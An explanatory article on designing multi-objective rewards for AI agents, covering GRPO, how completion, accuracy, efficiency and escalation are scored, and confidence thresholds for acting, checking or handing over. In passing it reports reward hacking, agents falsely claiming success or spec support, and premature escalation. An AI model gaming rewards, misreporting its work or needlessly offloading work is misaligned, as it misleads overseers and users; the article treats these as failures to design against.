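# Multi-objective reward design for AI agents: balancing task completion, efficiency, accuracy and escalation to humans

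## The four objectives and how a reward trains an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It might call a search tool, edit a file or write to a customer, then read the result and act again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as having two parts, the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps track of the work.

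In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward leaves out some aspect of the model's behaviour, training improves that aspect only by accident.

People who deploy an agent usually want it to finish the task (completion), be right in what it tells them (accuracy), spend little (efficiency), and turn to a person when it needs one (escalation). These objectives conflict. For example, running a test suite again costs money but sometimes catches an error, and asking a customer a question takes their time but sometimes prevents a wrong refund. Multi-objective reward design means deciding how much of one objective to give up for another and expressing that decision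 in a form that training can optimise.

### From rollout to update

At every point in a task, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything in its context. This assignment is the agent's policy, and training changes it.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, describe a simple question-answering rollout using a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. When the model finishes writing a search query, generation pauses while a retriever adds Wikipedia passages to the context, then resumes. The rollout ends when the model gives an answer, stops writing, or reaches 10 turns or 8,192 tokens. A fixed rule then compares the answer with reference answers and returns a single score between 0 and 1. An agent that works on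 code or customer accounts has different tools and a longer loop, but the structure is the same.

A raw score gives the optimiser no direction. A reward of 0.6 is excellent where most attempts earn 0.1 and poor where most earn 0.9, so the method needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with each other:

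advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

This is called group normalisation, and the size of the group varies. Jayadas and colleagues ran 5 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 16.

In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts at refunding a customer. A correct refund earns 1, with 0.2 deducted if the agent repeats its checks, and passing the customer to a person earns 0.2. The four attempts are a correct refund, a correct refund with repeated checks, a handoff to a person and a failure, which score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41.

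| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund in few steps | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| Correct refund after repeated checks | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Handover to a person | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Wrong refund | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The update makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely. The repeated checks belong to an above-average rollout, so training reinforces them despite the deduction. If the same rollout is instead grouped with three quick, correct refunds, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the mean rises to 0.95, and the advantage of the rollout with the repeated checks falls to −1.73. Training now makes that rollout less likely, although its reward hasn't changed. A small deduction for repeated checks therefore tends to discourage them outright only once most attempts at the task succeed.

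When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Jayadas and colleagues point out, the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong. For escalation, this means that a reward for good questions has nothing to reinforce if none of the sampled rollouts contains a question to a human.

GRPO also limits the size of each update, so one lucky group of rollouts cannot change the policy very much. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability for a rollout to the old policy's, and it clips that ratio. The Jayadas set-up clips it to between 0.8 and 1.2.

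When GRPO uses a single reward at the end, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026) contrasts this with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, because PPO computes a separate signal for each token. If an agent rereads the same file four times on the way to a correct fix, a single final reward gives the rereading as much credit as the fix. The alternative is to reward each step. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a second model scores every reasoning step, the method normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This separates useful steps from idle ones, provided that the second model scores the useful ones higher.

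Many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, called the reference model. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two models agree. *DeepSeekMath* sets the weight at 0.04, and both *DeepSeek-R1* and Jayadas and colleagues set it at 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes the penalty to leave the model freer to explore. The penalty acts like another objective, though designers seldom list it as one, because it favours whatever habits the starting model had, including its habits of checking and asking.

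### How each objective becomes a number

Completion is judged by the state the agent leaves behind when it stops. For coding tasks, a program runs a test suite on the agent's work. For office and service tasks, it checks the records. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, computes its reward from the final database and the agent's messages to the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the database must exactly match the one correct outcome, and the messages must contain the required information, which a program searches for as literal strings.

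Accuracy concerns whether the agent's answers and claims are true. For a short factual answer, the scorer can require a word-for-word match with the reference or give partial credit for overlapping words. An agent's claims about its own work are harder to score. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) compare what an agent said with the data it retrieved, the policy it was supposed to follow, and the actions it took.

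Completion and accuracy are separate objectives, even though an agent that gets things right will mostly finish them too. Suppose a specification asks for a parser that returns a fallback value when parsing fails, but doesn't name the value. One agent writes zero and reports that the specification requires it, and the hidden test happens to expect zero. Another agent asks the project's owner, learns that the answer is zero, and writes the same code. The tests give both full marks, although the first agent's report is false. The missing fallback value comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a question. They built their own tasks with too many missing values to guess.

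An agent can also be accurate without completing the task, as when it fails to make a refund and admits it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this honest failure and contrasts it with false success, where the agent announces a refund that the database does not show. False success is worse for the customer, who has no reason to chase the refund, but a reward that covers completion alone gives both a score of zero.

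Software can automatically count the tokens, tool calls, turns and seconds an agent uses, but these measures of efficiency can conflict. For example, three parallel searches save time but use more tokens. Counts also don't show whether a call was worth making, so Cao and colleagues add a language model's judgment of whether the agent repeated calls or continued after the task was done. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) includes efficiency in a combined reward. The reward gives credit for speed relative to other attempts in the same batch and deducts for redundant turns and overlong messages, alongside terms for quality and compliance with rules.

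Scoring escalation requires knowing whether the situation called for a person and whether the agent turned to one. A check in *SCOPE* (2026), written for customer-service conversations, passes a reply only if the two match, so a needless transfer fails just as a missing one does. Trinh and colleagues score individual questions. They remove necessary information from a task, keep a list of the gaps, and count a question as relevant if it targets one of them. Their summary score, Ask-F1, combines the relevance of the questions with the share of gaps resolved. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand when help is necessary. Log files don't contain that information, so escalation takes the most work to label of the four objectives.

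### Where the scores come from

Tests and exact comparisons are the scorers that take the fewest resources to run, and their results are the hardest to dispute, but they check only part of an agent's behavior. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) lists what a comparison of final states does not check in a successor of *τ-bench*: whether the agent obtained the required confirmations, verified its work after acting, and used the prescribed tools. An agent could skip every verification step without losing any score, as long as the final records were correct.

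Designers use a judge for such matters, usually another language model with a rubric. Cao and colleagues give their judge the policy, the correct outcome and the whole transcript, and have it identify the turn where something went wrong. A related tool is the reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people, or a model used in their place, would prefer.

An agent also needs someone to converse with during training, and using real customers is slow and risky. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In HiL-Bench, a language model plays a knowledgeable colleague. It supplies the missing information if the agent's question targets a registered gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The designer chooses how patient and helpful these simulated people are, so an agent trained with them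 learns how much a question burdens someone from simulated reactions rather than real ones.

The separate scores then have to reach the optimiser. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a guide for builders of training environments, has the scoring program return each component as well as a total. Its weather-query example has three yes-or-no components: the right call, well-formed arguments, and no extra text. GRPO uses only the total, so a correct call with malformed arguments and a wrong call with well-formed ones can get the same total.

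Each of these scorers measures only a proxy for the goal. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward but that the designer did not want. In the classic example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent plays a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats this as an instance of a wider problem: rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best. The exception is a reward equal to the change in some fixed score of the agent's situation, because an agent that returns to where it started then earns nothing overall. An office agent can have the same problem if its reward includes a bonus for every test run, since the highest-scoring policy may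 be to run tests until the budget is gone.

Learned reward models are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use them for the mathematics and coding rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

### Questions, approvals and handovers

Escalation covers three acts that require very different amounts of effort from the human. One is a clarifying question, which the agent asks when it lacks a fact but is keeping the task. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent asks which one, offers fixed options with a default in case nobody replies in time, and then finishes the task.

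With a request for approval the agent already has a plan and lacks permission. The person has only to accept or reject it, though doing so responsibly means reading the plan. In a full handover the person takes over the work, and its cost depends heavily on what the agent passes along. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the original goal word for word, a summary of what has worked and failed, the reason for stopping, the saved state, and a suggested next step that the agent labels as a suggestion. (Abstention differs from all three: the agent declines to answer, and perhaps nobody takes over. Some rewards pay for that too.)

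Sources define escalation differently. *SCOPE* counts opening a support ticket for a human specialist as an escalation, but not asking a clarifying question or giving the customer a phone number. Two published escalation rates may therefore count different acts. A reward with a single penalty for "escalating" also treats different acts alike, penalizing a ten-second question as much as an abandoned task.

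An agent can check its work too much or too little, and it can escalate too readily or not readily enough. Over-verification is checking that takes more effort than the errors it is likely to catch would justify, such as running tests a fifth time on unchanged code. The opposite failure is making an edit that breaks something and not checking it. Premature escalation is handing a person something the agent could have settled itself with less total effort and harm. The opposite failure is guessing without telling anyone. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) describe how an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong spreads errors at scale, while one that always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to replace.

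A reward can easily penalize escalating too often but not too rarely, or the reverse. According to *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a transfer to a human is the intended solution in only 8 of the 165 tasks in *τ-bench*, so never transferring would make an agent fail at most those eight. Excessive escalation is also not always the agent's fault. *CHAP* treats a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that approval prompts can come too often, or after the decision that mattered.

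### Rewards, prompts and deployment rules

Suppose a shop wants its agent to consult a person before any refund above $500. It has three ways of bringing this about.

It can write the instruction into the prompt. This changes none of the agent's parameters, takes effect immediately and lasts until someone deletes the instruction. How reliably the agent complies depends on its earlier training.

Developers can also build a rule into the software around the model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the runtime suspends the agent when a plan exceeds a risk threshold and resumes only after a human answers. The rule applies regardless of the policy's probabilities, but only in cases that somebody foresaw and could express in code. For example, a limit on individual refunds could let through two $300 refunds to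 the same customer that together exceed it.

The shop can also train the agent with a reward that deducts for large refunds made without consultation. This makes such refunds less likely but doesn't rule them out in any given conversation. The training may also carry over to cases nobody listed, such as the split refund. However, the agent doesn't receive the reward after deployment. If reviewers become scarce and their time doubles in price, the shop can edit a prompt or a rule the same afternoon, but the trained policy will still reflect the old price until the agent is retrained. A hard limit like the $500 threshold therefore belongs in a rule, and the reward is better suited to judgments that nobody can specify in advance.

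## What a set of weights tells an agent to do: thresholds for acting, checking and escalating

Once a designer has fixed the scores, they can calculate which behaviour earns the most reward. The calculation assumes an ideal agent that knows its own chance of being right and always takes the option with the highest expected reward. Trained models often fall short of this behaviour, but training pushes them toward it, so a designer should work it out before spending money on training.

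### Acting or declining

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and declining earns 0. An agent that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering. That exceeds zero only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 1, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. With L = 3 the threshold is 75 percent, and with L = 9 it is 90 percent. If L = 0, the agent should always answer, because a wrong guess carries no penalty.

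This is a form of Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject uncertain cases. In the usual version, an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the system accepts a label only if its probability exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The probability estimate doesn't need to be exact, since the system makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. For language-model agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the equivalent result that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error, provided that the agent's confidence is accurate.

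Suppose a shop's agent has worked out a refund and is right about it with probability p. A right refund earns a reward of 1, a wrong one loses 3, and handing the case to a person earns 0.2. Issuing the refund has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.8, so the agent issues the refund above that threshold and hands the case over below it.

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores. A handover earns 0.8 less than a right refund, and a wrong refund earns 4 less, so the threshold is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8, as before. Doubling all three scores, or adding 10 to each, does not change it. Raising only the handover credit, to 0.7, raises the threshold to 0.925.

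### Adding a check

Now let the agent look up the order first. The check costs 0.05 and always reveals whether the refund is right. If it is, the agent issues it and earns 1. Otherwise the agent hands over and earns 0.2. Checking is therefore worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.8p

Checking first beats handing over at once when 0.8p exceeds 0.05, which means p is above 0.0625. Acting without a check beats checking when 4p − 3 exceeds 0.15 + 0.8p, which means p is above about 0.984. The agent checks when p is between those two cut-offs.

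| Cost of check | Handover earns | Hands over at once | Checks | Acts without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check available | 0.2 | p below 0.8 | – | p above 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | p below 0.0625 | 0.0625 to 0.984 | p above 0.984 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | p below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.906 | p above 0.906 |
| 0 | 0.2 | never | always | never |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | p below 0.925 | never | p above 0.925 |

With a penalty of 0.3, checking is worth 0.8p − 0.1. It beats handing over when p exceeds 0.375, and acting beats it when p exceeds about 0.906. With no penalty, checking is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, which is always at least as good as the alternatives. Handing over ties with it at p = 0, and acting ties with it at p = 1. In the last row, checking is worth p + 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3, or 0.4 + 0.3p. This is less than the 0.7 for handing over unless p = 1, so the agent never checks.

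A reward with no penalty for checks therefore makes it optimal to check everything, including refunds the agent is 99.9 percent sure of. Whether this is over-verification depends on what checks cost the shop. Suppose a check costs the shop 0.3 but the reward deducts only 0.05. At p = 0.95, the check catches an error one time in twenty, and each catch replaces a loss of 3 with a gain of 0.2, so the check saves 0.16 on average. Checking then raises the agent's reward by 0.11 but leaves the shop 0.14 worse off. The same happens at p = 0.2, where a check has a one-in-five chance of avoiding a needless handover and is again worth 0.16 on average.

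The last row shows how a reward can produce premature escalation. Suppose a handover is really worth 0.2 to the shop, but the designer raised its credit to 0.7 to encourage caution. The agent used to check a refund at p = 0.6, which was worth 0.38 on average. It now hands that refund to a person, which is worth 0.2. It also hands over refunds at p = 0.91, where acting without a check was worth 0.64. The agent no longer checks any refunds, although the penalty for checking is still 0.3. A perfect check is worth most at the threshold between acting and handing over, and raising the handover credit from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers that maximum, before the penalty, from 0.64 to about 0.28. A designer who saw in the logs that checks had disappeared might reduce the penalty for checking, even though the handover credit was the cause.

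Some reward designs reduce the final reward by a percentage for each check instead of subtracting a fixed amount. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. With two boxes, one look reveals where the prize is, so the agent should guess when its confidence exceeds γ and look otherwise. The paper states this rule for any number of boxes, but it can fail when one look may not locate the prize. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, the agent's confidence is below γ, so under the rule it should look, but guessing immediately earns 0.33 on average and looking first earns 0.27.

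### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected reward from deciding after learning it, minus the expected reward from deciding now. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned, the information has no value, even if it removes a lot of doubt.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that a formula gives a check value only if it accounts for the agent's option to switch to another action after a bad result. Suppose the formula instead scores a check by how much it should lower the expected loss of the planned action. The agent's possible beliefs after the check average out to the belief it started with, so the expected reduction is always zero and a planner that uses this score never checks.

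Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the order lookup gives the correct verdict 90 percent of the time, whether the refund is right or wrong. At p = 0.9, acting at once has an expected reward of 0.6. If the agent checks first, there is an 81 percent chance that the lookup confirms a right refund, a 1 percent chance that it confirms a wrong one, and an 18 percent chance that it rejects the refund and the agent hands the case to a human. The expected reward is then 0.81 − 0.03 + 0.036 = 0.816, before subtracting the penalty for checking. The lookup is therefore worthwhile if that penalty is below 0.216, compared with 0.32 for a perfect lookup.

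At p = 0.98 the same lookup doesn't help, because an objection lowers the agent's confidence only to about 0.84. That is still above the threshold of 0.8, so the agent would issue the refund anyway. Below about p = 0.31, even a confirmation leaves the agent's confidence under 0.8, so it hands over the case either way. The agent gains nothing from an unreliable check in these ranges, even if the check carries no penalty. If it obeys every objection at p = 0.98, it does worse than an agent that never checks.

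The best decision depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. Wang and colleagues describe an agent with a 60-day-old shipping address in memory, which can send routine documents there without asking but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. They prove that, with an imperfect check that carries a suitable penalty, the best decision moves from acting to checking to declining without a check as the penalty for an error rises. In the refund example at p = 0.9, a confirmation from the 90 percent lookup raises confidence to about 0.988. Once the penalty for a wrong refund exceeds about 65, even that confidence doesn't justify acting, so the agent should skip the lookup and hand over immediately. If the check is perfect and its penalty is small enough, checking remains the best choice however high the stakes.

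Wang and colleagues built these calculations into a gate between an agent's plan and its execution, and tested it on 640 instances from ToolSandbox, a simulated tool-use environment. An agent that always went ahead had a harmful-approval rate of 67 percent. Running every check cut the rate to 24 percent, at an average cost of 1.98 per instance. The gate cut it to zero at an average cost of 1.22, but let only 44 percent of proposed actions proceed. The harm rate over whole episodes was still 7 percent, and task success was 73.9 percent, compared with 74.6 percent when every check was run. Because the gate applies the thresholds while the agent runs, the experiment supports the calculations but doesn't test whether training on a reward would produce the same behaviour.

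Asking a person a question is also a check, and it takes that person's effort. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent compare the expected gain from asking with the burden on the user, so the same doubt can justify a question in a medical diagnosis but not in a casual game. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the gain by turning each task into an optimisation problem. A solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could be if a particular fact stays unknown. The benchmark also includes missing facts that don't affect the best plan, and asking about one earns nothing even if the question sounds relevant.

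### Reversible actions, irreversible ones and waiting

The loss of 3 in the refund example applies when the shop cannot get the money back. If the shop can recall a wrong refund the same day for a total loss of 0.5, issuing a refund is worth 1.5p − 0.5, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.8 to about 0.47. An agent that requires the same confidence for both kinds of refund will escalate too many of the recallable ones.

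An agent can also learn what a user wants by taking a reversible action and letting the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) covers settings where this is possible. Its agent scores an action partly by how well it could act after the correction, and compares this with how well it could act after the user answers a question. Showing a customer a draft that they can reject may take less effort than asking three questions first.

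*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to choose what kind of step a separate language-model agent takes next, including asking, acting reversibly and committing irreversibly. The controller's score subtracts a weighted penalty for each interaction and a weighted probability that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorisation. Other rewards can still outweigh the penalty for breaking the rule. If an unauthorised transfer is penalised by 10 but earns 11 from the rest of the reward, the transfer is the best choice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues for this reason that authorisation can't be enforced by a penalty alone, and also caps the probability of a severe loss. The cap matters because expected reward is the same for a 1 percent chance of losing 300 as for a certain loss of 3.

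*Proactive Service Agents* also treats staying silent as an action, because it lets the agent observe more before committing itself. For example, if a courier's scan will show within the hour whether the customer returned the goods, the agent can check by waiting for the scan. If the reward deducts 0.05 for the delay, the thresholds are the same as for the lookup with a 0.05 penalty. A reward that scores only acting and handing over would make the agent choose too early.

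### Deciding partway through a task

So far the agent has decided only once, but in a long task it gathers evidence as it works and could escalate at any step. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out when it should. A small language model writes an answer and may hand over to a larger one at any point. Although the helper is a model rather than a human, the formula has the same parts: the helper's reliability, the penalty for calling it and the penalty for an error.

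Call the agent's current belief that it will succeed B, the helper's chance of being right q, the cost of escalating γ, and the cost of a wrong answer L, measured relative to a right one. Each further step costs κ, and n steps remain. Escalating costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs nκ + (1 − B)L. Escalating is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + nκ/L

This threshold rises with the helper's reliability and falls as the penalty for their time grows. Under the formula, the refund example's 0.2 for a handover could stand for a perfect reviewer with a time penalty of 0.8, or for a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time with a time penalty of 0.6. Both give a threshold of 0.8. If reviewers become less accurate and the credit stays at 0.2, the agent will escalate cases it should have kept.

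The formula compares escalating now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem and calculates backwards from the last step. At each step, the agent compares escalating with accepting the penalty for one more step and choosing optimally afterwards. Shaikh proves that, if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the attempt will succeed, the best policy is a threshold on B at every step, which can rise or fall over time. The penalties for remaining steps favour escalating early, while the prospect of better evidence favours waiting.

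In the simulation, the small model succeeds 60 percent of the time and the helper 90 percent. Answers run to 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for escalating and 1 for an error. The one-step formula sets the first threshold at 0.828. The agent starts with a belief of 0.6, so it escalates 62 percent of queries at the first step. The optimal-stopping thresholds stay between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer because the penalty for looking again is very small. They jump to 0.75 at the end, when the agent can no longer look again.

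| Policy in the simulation | Accuracy | Computing cost per query | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| One-step formula | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

Shaikh acknowledges that the policies that escalate selectively beat the helper only because the simulated helper is equally reliable on easy and hard queries. A single constant threshold tuned in advance reached 95.8 percent at the same cost as optimal stopping. A designer with data for tuning may therefore gain little from the full optimal-stopping calculation.

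All of this depends on B being accurate. Shaikh proves that an agent using the one-step threshold has an excess cost of at most L times the average error in its belief. On the refund scale, L is 4, so beliefs that are off by 0.05 on average add at most 0.2 per case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount. An agent that overestimates the probability by 0.1 issues refunds when the true probability is as low as 0.7, where acting is worth −0.2 and a handover is worth 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For the shop, that could mean different thresholds for damaged goods and late deliveries.

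Confident errors do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failing queries in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 percent even though the agent needed more help. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The tuned constant threshold supports that, but the rule matters too, because the one-step formula did clearly worse than optimal stopping with equally accurate beliefs.

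Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters that could escalate to one with 7 billion. The small model alone solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the large one alone solved 80.9 percent. Escalating whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 0.5 solved 74.7 percent. This policy escalated 37 percent of tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through the answer, and the two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model alone. Tokens from the larger model cost more, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens. The experiment used a constant threshold and did not test the optimal-stopping policy. Early decisions also rested on weak evidence, because the estimate was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures at the start of an answer, though it improved as the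 answer grew.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, reach a similar rule for abstention. Giving up earns a fixed fallback reward, and the model stops as soon as its estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below that reward. On competition mathematics, the small model Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time. When the rule made it abstain on 90 percent of the problems, it was right on 64 percent of the rest, compared with 34 percent for the best method that decided at a fixed point. The rule can abandon an attempt that would have recovered, so waiting can again have value. Davidov and colleagues also note that a fixed fallback reward ignores progress, although a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

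### Reading the trade-offs off a finished reward

Designers often choose weights without working out what they imply. They can also start from a finished reward and calculate which risks it makes worthwhile. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for published rewards used to train self-driving cars in simulation. They compared a successful trip, a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, then solved for the success rate at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. They call this rate the indifference point.

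One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 20 steps and that a parked car runs out the limit of 100 steps:

- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- parked: −1
- crash after 10 steps: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

The indifference point solves −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. The threshold is this low, despite a collision penalty that is large relative to the success bonus of 1, because a parked car also incurs the time charge. Without that charge, the indifference point would be about 0.93.

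Knox and colleagues could estimate these scores for nine published rewards. Seven of them scored a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. Even the most cautious of the nine scored driving above staying parked at a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

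One argument for a light collision penalty is that a heavy one can stop learning altogether. A beginner crashes often, so its best available policy is to stay parked, and the car never improves. The refund agent has the same problem if it starts out right only half the time, because handing every case to a human then scores best. Knox and colleagues accept the problem, but suggest either starting from a better policy or temporarily lowering the penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to know the true value. The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had all adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

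For an office agent, the three outcomes are a right action, a wrong action and an immediate handover, and the indifference point is the threshold from Chow's rule. As with the parked car, the reward may also include a time penalty. If the penalty applies while the agent waits for a person, and a typical wait subtracts 0.6, the refund agent's handover is worth −0.4 instead of 0.2, and its threshold for acting drops from 0.8 to 0.65. A designer who added the penalty to speed up the agent's work would also have made it act on refunds when it is less sure of being right.

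Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which makes such exchange rates easier to judge. In the refund reward with a penalty of 0.05 per check, a wrong refund scores 4 less than a right one, equal to the penalty for 80 checks. A handover scores 0.8 less than a right refund, equal to 16 checks. If a check costs 10 cents, a wrong refund therefore counts as an $8 loss and a handover as a $1.60 loss. If a handover actually costs the shop $5 in staff time, the handover credit is too high, and the shop can see this before training.

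Behaviour can also reveal how an agent weighs errors against escalations when nobody has written down a reward. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, along with a statement of how accurate such predictions usually are. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano. By Chow's rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about eleven times as bad. The prompts in these runs mentioned no costs, so a company that swapped one model for the other would change its escalation policy without deciding to.

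## Ways to combine objectives: weighted sums, gates, constraints and priority orders

The refund reward adds and subtracts its terms, so skipping 80 checks can raise it enough to offset one wrong refund. Adding is one form of scalarisation, which is any rule that turns several reward components into one number. Other rules trade off the components at different rates, and some don't allow certain trade-offs at all.

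### The Pareto front

Before the scores are combined, each rollout has a list of scores, called a vector, with one score for each objective, and each policy has a vector of its average scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that vectors, unlike single numbers, can't always be ranked. One policy dominates another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

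Suppose an agent could learn any of three policies, with these scores for accuracy and economy on a scale from 0 to 1:

- thorough: (1, 0)
- quick: (0, 1)
- middle: (0.45, 0.45)

In any pair of these three policies, each is better on one of the two objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. A policy scoring (0.4, 0.4) would not be, because the middle policy beats it on both objectives. A designer can therefore discard policies that are not on the front, but needs another rule to choose among the rest.

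### Weighted sums

The usual rule is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results:

reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

A weighted sum is easy to compute, and the exchange rate between two components is the same whatever their levels. Weighted sums are also common outside language models. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) have a model write robot rewards as weighted sums with one component for each subtask.

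A weighted sum cannot select some policies on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. If accuracy has weight w and economy has weight 1 − w, the thorough policy scores w, the quick policy scores 1 − w, and the middle policy scores 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the middle policy never wins. The quick policy is best when w is below 0.5, and the thorough policy is best when w is above 0.5. If the middle policy scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

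On a graph, the middle policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two, in a concave region of the front. A designer who tries many sets of weights and sees only thorough and quick agents could wrongly conclude that no balanced policy exists. Hayes and colleagues describe a milder case from engineering, the control of a wet clutch. One research team wrote a single reward for fast, smooth engagement and got acceptable results. A later team examined the policies that several scoring rules produced and found some that were better than the first team's.

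### Averages and single tasks

An agent that uses the thorough policy on half its tasks and the quick policy on the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle policy on both objectives. More generally, according to Hayes and colleagues, if the designer allows random mixing, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find can cover every trade-off on the front. A shop that cares only about its monthly averages therefore loses nothing by using a weighted sum.

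Customers may object to an agent that balances accuracy and expense only on average, because half of them get a careful, expensive answer, the other half get a cheap, wrong one, and nobody gets a balanced one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, only the average arrival time matters, because early days make up for late ones, but if the employer fines each late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day. They also point out that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, however good the average result.

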